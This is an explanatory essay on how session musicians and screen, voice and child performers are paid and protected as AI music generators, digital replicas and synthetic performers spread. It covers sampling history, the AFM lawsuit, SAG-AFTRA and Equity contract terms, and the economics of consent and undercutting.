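A drummer can charge more if producers know he is better. If his chance of a successful beat is 1 in 50, hiring him is worth 500 more than hiring the next drummer, and he can ask for 350. But producers can't find a player they liked on a record if it doesn't name its players, so a credit on the sleeve can be worth money at the next booking.

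Brown knew who Stubblefield was, but he had an unusually good fallback. He employed a second excellent drummer, John "Jabo" Starks, who often played alongside Stubblefield on stage. The producers who later wanted Stubblefield's sound didn't need to bargain with him, because they could get it from the record.

### Sample libraries

A sample library is a collection of recorded single notes, drum hits or short patterns, sold to composers who can arrange them into new parts on a computer. The players agree to be sampled, unlike Stubblefield and Coleman, who could hardly have foreseen sampling when they recorded. But once a company has recorded every note of a cello, composers can keep writing new parts for it without another session.

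Unions met a similar problem with library music, the ready-made recordings that film and television producers license instead of commissioning their own. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) describes the British Musicians' Union's 1965–1978 embargo on recording such music, and the secrecy and anonymity of the session players who made it. Buyers wanted a mood for a scene and had no reason to ask who was playing, which made the players easy to replace.

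Stubblefield and Starks later recorded the sounds for "Funkmasters", an add-on to the drum software EZDrummer, according to Drumhead Authority. A buyer of that product wants those two drummers, so the software company couldn't simply have hired another one. By then, decades of unpaid sampling had made Stubblefield famous enough to sell a sampled version of his own playing.

Companies rarely publicise what they pay such players. A single session fee is a buyout, while with a royalty the player shares the risk. Stubblefield charged a royalty for ready-to-sample beats he recorded for a special DVD of *Copyright Criminals*, a documentary about music and copyright. China Daily reported that anyone could use them in return for credit and 15 percent of commercial sales. He would have earned $1,500 from a song with $10,000 in sales, about three times today's minimum session fee.

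Those new beats had to compete with the old one. A producer who wanted the sound of Brown's record could still sample it, with or without a licence, and one who wanted only the pattern could have someone else play it. Stubblefield was in much the same position as Gayanne Potter, whose voice was on sale through a company she didn't control.

### What the AI licences offer, and to whom

AI music generators turn a typed description into a finished song, including all the instruments. The two best known are Suno and Udio. Universal, Warner and Sony, the three largest record companies, sued both in June 2024 for copying recordings to train their systems.

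In one example from the companies' complaints, copying a style came close to copying a person. A prompt for "1950s rock and roll" with a few more descriptive words, but no artist's name, produced 29 pieces that evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", according to the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026). A piece that sounds like that record also sounds like the musicians who backed Berry on it, but the example concerned only Berry.

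Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and then Suno the following month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music, alleging member recordings were licensed*. Both record companies licensed their catalogues for new AI services. By September 2026, Sony had not settled with either generator, and Universal had not settled with Suno.

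The licences distinguish between featured artists and everyone else on the record. mxdwn reported that the new systems would train on music by artists who had opted in, and that those artists would be compensated. Warner's deal with Udio covers both its recordings and its music publishing business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025), so it also applies to songwriters. The drummer on "Funky Drummer" was not in any of these groups, which were the ones that had rights in the track.

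Udio's planned service, reportedly called Starstruck, will let fans make new versions and remixes of songs. Users must reportedly choose an artist and a recording before generating anything, and the participating rights holders will own the results. A featured artist can therefore withhold something that fans ask for by name, as Grimes could with her AI voice. If a popular singer refuses to take part, her fans have less reason to subscribe.

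New artists may not have that choice in practice. In June 2026, 31 music organisations warned in an open letter that artists and songwriters were facing AI clauses as a standard condition of signing a deal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. An unknown singer is in much the same bargaining position as the drummer in the worked example, because the record company can sign someone else who will accept the clause.

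Session players have two problems with AI licences. Even a distinctive bass player is only one of many thousands of replaceable contributors to the training of a general system. In a remix of a particular song, that player's part may be essential, but the record company already owns the recording and the fan chose the song for its singer.

A right to veto the second kind of use would give each session musician a lot of power, perhaps too much. Suppose a licence for one song is worth 100 and ten players each have a veto. If each asks for 15, their demands total 150, so the deal fails and nobody is paid. Collective terms avoid this by fixing the players' share in advance, but they tend to pay distinctive and ordinary players the same.

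### The union's case against the record companies

The AFM's recording contract already contains rules for later uses of a recording. Most of them pay by formula.

| Use of a finished recording | What the record company owes |
|---|---|
| Sales and streaming | A small percentage of revenue, to several funds |
| A sample in another song | Usually $400 for the first and $250 for each further one, to a fund |
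| A purpose with its own AFM agreement, such as film | What each player would have earned from a new session for that purpose |
| A video game | A percentage of the company's licensing income |
| Training an AI music generator | In dispute |

The film rule comes from a "new use" clause whose earliest versions date from the 1940s. If a record company uses a recording for a purpose that the contract doesn't cover, it must pay the musicians as though they had made it for that purpose. This makes sense when the old recording replaces a new session. A studio that puts an existing song in a film avoids hiring an orchestra, and the clause removes much of the saving.

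The clause fits AI training badly because there were no AI training sessions for the recordings to replace. The AFM sued Universal and Warner on 5 June 2026, arguing that the companies' licences were a new use and that they owed the musicians both payment and a list of the recordings. Universal replied that the clause sets no rate, and that the rate comes from whichever union agreement covers the new purpose. It argued that it owes nothing because no agreement covers AI. The union called the companies' reading "nonsensical" and said that it would undo a bargain the two sides made in 1999, according to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026).

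The companies' interpretation would make the clause weakest against technologies that nobody has bargained over yet, where it seems most useful. But the contract's history gives them some support. Warner's lawyer told the court that the rules for video games and foreign licences also began with a dispute over whether any existing agreement applied, and that the two sides resolved it by bargaining. The union, however, uses the same history to argue that the clause's meaning was open to dispute and that a judge shouldn't dismiss the case early.

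The union also argues that the sampling rates, which cover putting part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song, could apply to part of what the AI companies do. That argument is more convincing for a remix of a chosen recording than for a general system that generates new sounds. At a hearing in July, Judge Edgardo Ramos asked the companies why they shouldn't pay the music's authors, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. His question was not a ruling, and the two sides were still filing arguments about dismissal in September.

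To see what the clause might be worth, suppose the parties agreed to treat AI training like an ordinary recording session. A quartet costs about $2,441, which is five times the minimum fee because the leader gets double. If the session produces four songs, that is $610 a song, of which each side musician would receive $122. At that rate, 10,000 songs would cost a record company about $6.1 million. A drummer whose beat the AI imitated thousands of times would get the same $122 a song as one whose playing had no effect on its output.

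The lawsuit is also part of a larger negotiation. The recording contract expired in January 2026, and the two sides extended it to the end of July. Warner's parent company accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". The accusation has some merit, because a credible claim for damages makes it more expensive for the companies to hold out. The union started a public campaign on 20 October, two weeks before talks were due to resume.

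The campaign asks for consent, credit and compensation. The union wants musicians to be able to approve or refuse the use of their work for AI training and to receive a share of the licensing deals, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026). The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, argues that the underlying question is whether owning a recording gives a company authority to license the human performances on it.

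The three demands would help different players. Compensation by formula would pay everyone who played on a licensed recording. Credit would mostly help distinctive players whom producers can't currently identify, and it might let a few of them sell their own replicas or sample libraries. An individual right of consent would help well-known players most. It would help unknown players mainly if the union could stop record companies from requiring consent as a condition of the job.

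Singers on recordings already have some protection against being copied. Under the contract described by SAG-AFTRA (2024), the union that represents them, a company must obtain clear consent, with reasonably specific details of the intended use, before it releases a recording that digitally replicates an artist's voice. Listeners can often tell whose voice they are hearing, so a rule about voice replicas is fairly easy to apply. Showing that a generated drum track replicates one particular drummer would be harder.

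### Measuring the loss of session work

Nobody seems to have measured how much session work AI music has taken. The most commonly cited figure comes from the streaming service Deezer, which said in April 2026 that it was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 44 percent of all new uploads. This measures the supply of AI music. Many of those tracks may have almost no listeners, and most of the people who made them would never have hired a session musician.

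The record companies' statements are no better as evidence. In 2024 they told the courts that AI recordings risked "overrunning the market for human-made sound recordings", and the union now quotes that statement against them. But the companies were making a prediction while seeking damages, and they later licensed the same technology.

The union may already hold better data. For each session under its contract, the leader and the employer fill in a form with the date, hours, song titles and every player's name, and list overdubbed parts separately. Researchers could use these forms to see whether bookings have fallen faster for instruments that AI imitates well than for others, or faster for cheap sessions than for expensive ones. Union sessions with budgets small enough for reduced rates pay $274.32 instead of $488.29, and their producers probably have the most reason to try an AI generator.

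The forms would miss a lot of work, since many musicians now record at home for clients who have never signed a union contract. They also wouldn't explain a fall in sessions. Producers file no form when they use a sample library, a drum machine or Suno, so the forms wouldn't show which of these replaced a session.

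## Union agreements on digital replicas and synthetic performers

The actors' unions already have contracts that set terms for digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA has negotiated these terms for American film, television, advertising and video games, and Equity, the British performers' union, agreed similar terms with producers in November 2026. The musicians' union is fighting in court over what record companies owe its members for AI training.

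### What a union adds to a right of refusal

A right to refuse a replica is little use to an actor whom a producer can easily replace. A union can set a minimum fee so that members don't undercut one another, and it can organise a strike.

Suppose a series needs 100 actors and is worth 10,000 to a studio before paying the actors. Each actor could earn 20 elsewhere, and equally good actors would take any of the parts for 20. The table applies the bargaining formula used for the cartoon actor to these invented figures.

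| Situation | What the studio can make without a deal | Pay for all 100 | Pay each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor bargains alone | The whole series, with other actors at 20 each | 2,000 | 20 |
| All actors can strike together | Nothing | 6,000 | 60 |
| All can strike, but the studio may use their replicas | Half the series, worth 5,000 | 3,500 | 35 |

Usable replicas cost the actors 2,500 even if they never strike, because both sides know how a strike would go.

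Actors who bargain alone would also sell the right to use their replicas during a strike for far too little. If each replica lets the studio produce another 50 worth of the series, each consent lowers the group's pay by 25. The actor who signs bears only a hundredth of that loss, or 0.25. A studio could therefore offer each actor 1 for strike-time consent, spend 100 in total, and save 2,500 on pay. Segal's "yellow dog" contracts worked the same way. A rule in the union's contract avoids the problem because it binds every member at once.

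### The 2023 screen contract

Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract with the film and television studios, which followed a 118-day strike, a producer who uses an actor's digital replica in the film she was hired for must pay her for each day she would have worked on those scenes in person. She earns her daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) states that this pay counts as wages and that the replica's scenes can earn residuals, the payments actors receive when a film is shown again or released in new markets.

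An actor on $2,000 a day whose replica replaces three days of filming should get $6,000. The producer saves nothing on her wages, though it may save on sets, travel and crew. The producer must estimate the number of days in good faith and use objective criteria, but there is no real shoot to check the estimate against. If it estimates two days instead of three, the actor loses $2,000 and would find it hard to prove the mistake.

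A producer owes an actor nothing more for using her digital replica if her salary would have covered the work anyway, or if the replica appears in a scene she also performed in person. To use the replica in a different film, the producer needs separate consent and must pay at least the union's minimum for a day performer.

The daily-rate formula protects only the income from a job, but background actors, who fill out crowds and streets, have a rule that protects the job itself. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that studios could not use a replica to avoid hiring and paying a background actor, eNCA reported.

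The consent rules are weaker than they sound because a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a scan. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* acknowledges this but states that producers already made scanning a condition of work and were less open about it. Producers must now give 48 hours' notice in most cases and obtain a separate signature. Notice helps actors who can afford to turn the job down. For everyone else, the minimum fee is probably worth more than the right to refuse, because a producer can't require an actor to accept less to get the job.

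The 2023 contract also let a studio use an actor's replica during a strike if she had already agreed to that particular use. The union told members this would not affect its ability to strike effectively. That was plausible when studios had few replicas, but each new consent would have increased the work they could continue during a strike. SAG-AFTRA's later contracts have stricter strike terms.

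### Commercials: one and a half session fees

A performer normally earns a session fee for making a commercial, then further fees while the advertiser shows it or holds it in reserve. Under the commercials contract that took effect in April 2025, an advertiser that uses her digital replica to generate the performance owes her at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial, plus the same later fees (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). It doesn't owe the 1.5 fees if her pay for a session already covered the replica's work.

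Suppose a voice actor's session fee is $800 and the recording studio and engineer cost another $600, so a live session costs the advertiser $1,400. Using a replica of her voice costs $1,200 in fees to the actor and perhaps $50 to run, which saves the advertiser $150, leaving aside benefit contributions. The actor earns $400 more than she would have in the studio, while the studio and engineer lose the booking.

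The contract also prevents an advertiser from treating one consent as a permanent licence. Consent to future commercials covers only the same advertiser and product line, and production must begin while the advertiser may still use the original commercial, which is at most 24 months. Once its permission to keep the replica expires, the advertiser has 90 days to delete every copy and certify the deletion.

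The table shows the terms for synthetic performers, which mostly send money to the union's benefit plans because there is no donor to pay.

| Use of a synthetic performer | What the advertiser owes |
|---|---|
| With at least one human performer on camera | 1.5 session fees, benefit contributions and any applicable later fees, all to the benefit funds |
| With no human performer on camera | An amount negotiated with the union, to the benefit funds |
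| Mainly to save money on performers, which the contract forbids | Everything a human would have earned in the role, to the benefit plans |
| Made by prompting an AI system with a performer's name, image or recording | At least one session fee to that performer, who must also consent |

An advertiser who replaces one of two on-camera actors with a synthetic performer pays 1.5 session fees for that role, instead of the one fee a human would cost. This removes the saving on wages, but the advertiser could still save on travel, wardrobe and filming time.

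An advertiser that breaks the rule against using a synthetic performer mainly to save money has to pay only what it would have paid a human. Getting caught therefore costs it little more than complying would have. It still has some reason to comply, since a dispute with the union takes time and requires lawyers.

Payments to the benefit funds resemble payments to the musicians' fund that ended the 1942–44 recording ban. Both go to a group in which some members lost work to the technology, without anyone having to identify those members.

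During a strike, the commercials contract also automatically suspends any consent to create new performances with a replica, so an advertiser cannot get around the strike by collecting signatures beforehand.

### Video games: payment by the line

SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers won contract terms on AI in 2025 after a nearly year-long strike (Michigan Public, *Performers and video game companies reach deal that ends nearly yearlong strike*, 2025). Members ratified the contract with 95.04 percent of the vote (Particle.news, *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies AI Protections Deal, Concludes 11-Month Video Game Strike*).

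According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a game company that generates dialogue with a performer's vocal replica pays by the line, and a line is about ten words. A 6,000-word script would count as roughly 600 lines. Paying by the line suits games better than estimating working days, because a game may need thousands of short lines and the company can count them.

Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performer's pay. It must also tell performers in advance whether the replica will generate speech live, as Darth Vader's did in Fortnite, and whether it will use profanity or racial slurs. Most uses in later games require a new consent, which the company can't obtain when it first hires the performer. A voice actor whose character becomes popular can therefore use that popularity to negotiate, unlike a session drummer whose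 beat becomes famous.

Performers can suspend their consent to new generated material during a strike. If each performer has to do this individually, the protection is weaker than the automatic suspension in commercials. An actor who does nothing, or who wants to stay on good terms with the company, would let it keep using her replica.

Other SAG-AFTRA contracts add narrower protections. The union's recording contract generally prohibits blanket consent to voice replicas, and *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) explains that consent must be in a document separate from the artist's royalty agreement. Television animation producers must notify the union and bargain over any synthetic voice, including an animal's or a monster's, according to *A.I. for TV Animation* (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The 2023 screen contract exempted non-human characters, and the same exemption in animation would have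 excluded much of the work. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reported that members ratified new four-year animation contracts in October 2026.

### The 2026 screen contract

The union's newest contract with the film and television studios runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members approved it with 91.42 percent of the vote on a turnout of 19.25 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so about 18 percent of eligible members voted for it. The low turnout does not necessarily mean members were discontented, since Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, described ratification as widely expected.

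The studios asked for a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one to make the industry more stable. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the union agreed only once the employers had made the extra year worthwhile. The extra year is a real concession because AI is changing fast and the union must wait longer to renegotiate the whole contract.

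During a strike, studios may not use a replica in any way that requires the performer's consent if the performer could have refused to do the work in person. They can still make changes that need no consent, such as alterations that leave a scene substantially as scripted and performed. According to the Association of Talent Agents, "scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer had received by the last day she performed the scene. Otherwise a studio could rewrite the scene afterwards and use a replica to make the footage match.

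Studios now also need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, though they don't have to volunteer it. This might stop a studio from scanning a whole cast just in case. The rule does less to prevent replicas, which studios can now build from ordinary footage, so the limits on use matter more than the limits on scanning.

The new minimum fee for independently created replicas addresses undercutting more directly. Under the 2023 contract, a performer who had made a replica of herself could license it to a studio at any price they agreed on. An unknown actor might have accepted almost nothing in exchange for exposure, and others would have had to match her price. A studio must now pay at least the day performer rate, plus residuals if a human would have earned them. If one day's pay covers a whole role, a studio could still fill a part that takes ten days to film for a tenth of the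 usual minimum.

The contract also changes when studios can use an actor's replica to dub a performance into another language. They previously didn't need the actor's consent, but they will for productions that begin filming on or after 1 July 2027. A star such as Sylvester Stallone could then refuse a French version made with his replica, or charge for it. Since he might earn a fee by agreeing, the rule may do little for the actors who dub him.

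### The test for synthetic performers

Before the 2026 talks, the union was expected to ask for a payment nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid into a compensation fund the amount a union member would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider the proposal because they still saw synthetic performers as hypothetical.

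The studios agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one has to notify the union and bargain. If they can't agree, the union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, a delay that could be expensive for a producer who has already booked a crew and a studio.

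The synthetic must add this value compared with a replica as well as with a live actor. Suppose a character has to fall from a burning building, and no stunt performer could do it safely. A synthetic is clearly more useful than a live performer, but a replica of a union member could take the same fall, so danger alone doesn't justify the synthetic. To use the replica, the studio has to get the member's consent and pay. Crabtree-Ireland's example of a character who is meant to be synthetic in the story might pass.

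The rule therefore steers studios towards digital replicas, for which they pay a union member, over synthetic performers. It has the most effect in minor roles, because studios already have a reason to prefer a star's replica for a part written around her.

The union agreement protects a payment to some member, which is worth having, but it does not preserve the number of acting jobs. Because a replica can count as human performance under the agreement, a studio could fill twenty small parts with replicas of two or three inexpensive, willing actors. Those actors would earn at least the minimum each time, and the people who used to audition for such parts would earn nothing.

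The standard is arguably vague, since the two sides did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value", and TheWrap called the phrase very subjective. Crabtree-Ireland replied that studios feel the uncertainty too, and that it "is itself a deterrent". The entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman thinks the bargaining will let both sides work out the rules on real projects and make them more concrete in the next contract.

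His argument depends on the contract not limiting damages to the wages a human would have earned. Suppose a synthetic saves a studio $5,000 on a role. If damages were capped at $5,000, a studio certain to lose would still pay no more than it would have paid an actor, apart from legal costs. But if it has a one-in-three chance of paying $20,000, its expected loss is about $6,700, which is more than it saves. The punitive damages in Tom Waits's case gave advertisers a similar reason not to ignore a performer's refusal.

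Uncertainty could also work against the union. If the first arbitrator accepts a weak reason, such as a director's wish for an unusual face, other studios will probably use it too. As of May 2026, the studios still described synthetics as hypothetical, so the early cases will matter a lot.

### Equity's agreement with British producers

The Canary (2026) reported that Equity's existing agreement with Pact, the trade body for most British film and television producers, had no AI protections. British performers also have less legal protection because the UK has no general right to one's own image.

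In December 2025, Equity asked members whether they would refuse to let producers scan them on set. Turnout was 75.1 percent, and 99.6 percent of those who voted said they would refuse. That means about three quarters of all eligible voters, who numbered 7,746 according to Screen Daily, supported refusing.

Refusing scans costs performers less than a strike does, because they keep working and earning while producers lose the chance to build replicas from those scans. Refusing collectively also addresses the problem in SAG-AFTRA's FAQ that a producer can easily replace one actor who refuses a scan, since replacing that actor is harder when three quarters of the workforce would also refuse.

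The ballot only tested opinion, and Equity would have needed a formal one before taking action. Even so, Pact improved its offer. BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026) quoted the union threatening a formal ballot if the final terms weren't good enough. SAG-AFTRA's American contract, which passed in June, gave Equity a standard to demand in Britain. Equity then announced that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to Wiggin, a law firm.

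Equity and Pact reached a deal in November that would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. Producers would have to pay performers for using their replicas and get permission for each project, and they couldn't use a replica during a strike if the use required consent. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) took these replica terms from the Guardian because Equity's public summary was less specific.

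Equity asked for informed consent before anyone trained AI on a performance, but the deal does not explicitly require it. Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, called the terms "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*), which is hard to defend on AI training. SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract forbids training AI on performances without the union's consent. Its 2026 screen contract is weaker. A studio that sells performances to an outside company for training a public AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss payment.

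The deal also raises minimum fees by about 24 percent for the most expensive films and 9 percent for television. Because Equity negotiated pay and AI together, outsiders can't tell how much of a pay rise, if any, it gave up for the AI terms. The union recommended a yes vote, and the ballot closed on 30 November. Neither side appears to have announced the result by 5 December.

### Child voice actors

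Families who negotiate without a union can face much harsher terms. In June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association, a British group, published an *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* about a long-running animated series. A studio had offered the show's child voice actors contracts that let it use AI versions of their voices in all the franchise's commercial products, and had refused to remove the clause. In the letter, which has more than 2,000 signatures, the association asks for contracts with children to exclude AI altogether.

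The letter does not name the series, but Deadline linked the clause to *Peppa Pig*, according to eWeek's *Peppa Pig's AI Voice Fight Raises a Bigger Question About Child Actors*. TheWrap's *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* reported that Hasbro, which produces the show, said it could not comment on specific negotiations and that protecting child performers was "core to who Hasbro is".

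The agents object mainly that a small child can't give informed consent and that a parent shouldn't give permanent consent on the child's behalf. There also seems to be an economic problem, because a child's voice changes within a few years and a long-running series then has to hire someone new. A replica's voice doesn't change, so most of the work it takes would have gone to children who haven't yet auditioned.

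The first child's family may therefore accept a low price, because their child would soon have lost the part anyway. The children who would have played the part next have no say, just as the narrators who lost work when one colleague signed had none. According to Creative Bloq's *Peppa Pig faces its biggest controversy since its infamous banned episode*, the agents' association also worries that children lose jobs if their families refuse these clauses. If one family refused, the job would then simply go to the next child whose parents agree.

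A complete ban on replicas of minors would protect the later children, but it would also stop a family from licensing a single toy or game on good terms. A contract could limit the replica to one product and a few years, and require the child's own consent at 18 for anything further. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 screen contract does much less. It doesn't ban replicas of minors, but it forbids their use in nude or simulated sex scenes.

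### Work outside the contracts

Crabtree-Ireland said in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). The claim about speed is fair, since the union had replica rules in a national contract in 2023 and Congress has yet to pass the NO FAKES bill. But the rules bind only companies that have signed a contract with the union. According to the union's FAQ, it isn't seeking a total ban on AI partly because it can't control other companies and a ban could have unintended effects.

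SAG-AFTRA's membership rules forbid members to let anyone use their replicas in work that no union contract covers, and a company that takes over a replica from a commercial has to acknowledge this restriction. The rule stops members from undercutting the union minimum elsewhere. But a member could hardly follow it on an open marketplace such as the one ElevenLabs runs, because she wouldn't know which customers had signed a union contract. Nonmembers can sell there freely and will get some of the work that members turn down.

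The union has also tried to bring marketplaces under its terms. SAG-AFTRA told its members that Narrativ, a platform that licenses voice replicas for digital audio advertisements, had agreed to let them review each offer, including the product, before their replicas are used. This gives members a legal way to sell replicas, but advertisers will use Narrativ only if they think its voices or its legal safety are worth the extra cost.

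### Near rivals and proof of payment

Most of the money in these contracts goes to the person copied. A sound-alike who loses a commercial to a star's replica receives no part of the 1.5 session fees. Employers in commercials also generally contribute 23.5 percent on top of performers' pay to the union's common benefit plans, which adds $282 to a replica payment of $1,200. But members must earn enough to qualify for the health plan, so a sound-alike who loses too many bookings could also lose her coverage.

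Hiring quotas protect rivals better. Advertisers have to hire up to 45 extras on union terms for a crowd scene, and replicas don't count towards that number, though advertisers can still add digital people to the crowd. A quota works for crowds because any extra will do. It would be harder to write one for sound-alikes, whom producers hire only now and then. In its Darth Vader charge, SAG-AFTRA instead claimed that the employer had to bargain before giving such work to a replica.

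All these payments also depend on the union finding out that a replica was used. In games, the employer writes the usage report. Someone playing the game can count a character's lines but often can't hear which ones a machine generated. A film's producer likewise estimates the working days that determine an actor's pay.

Better tracking of replicas would help. The 2023 FAQ described talks with tracking companies, but few had offered a workable business model. The earlier animation contract requires regular meetings that cover ways to track replicas. Until tracking systems exist, an auditor could compare a game's final script with the performer's session records. Any line she never recorded must have come from a replica or another actor, and the company should be able to show whom it paid.
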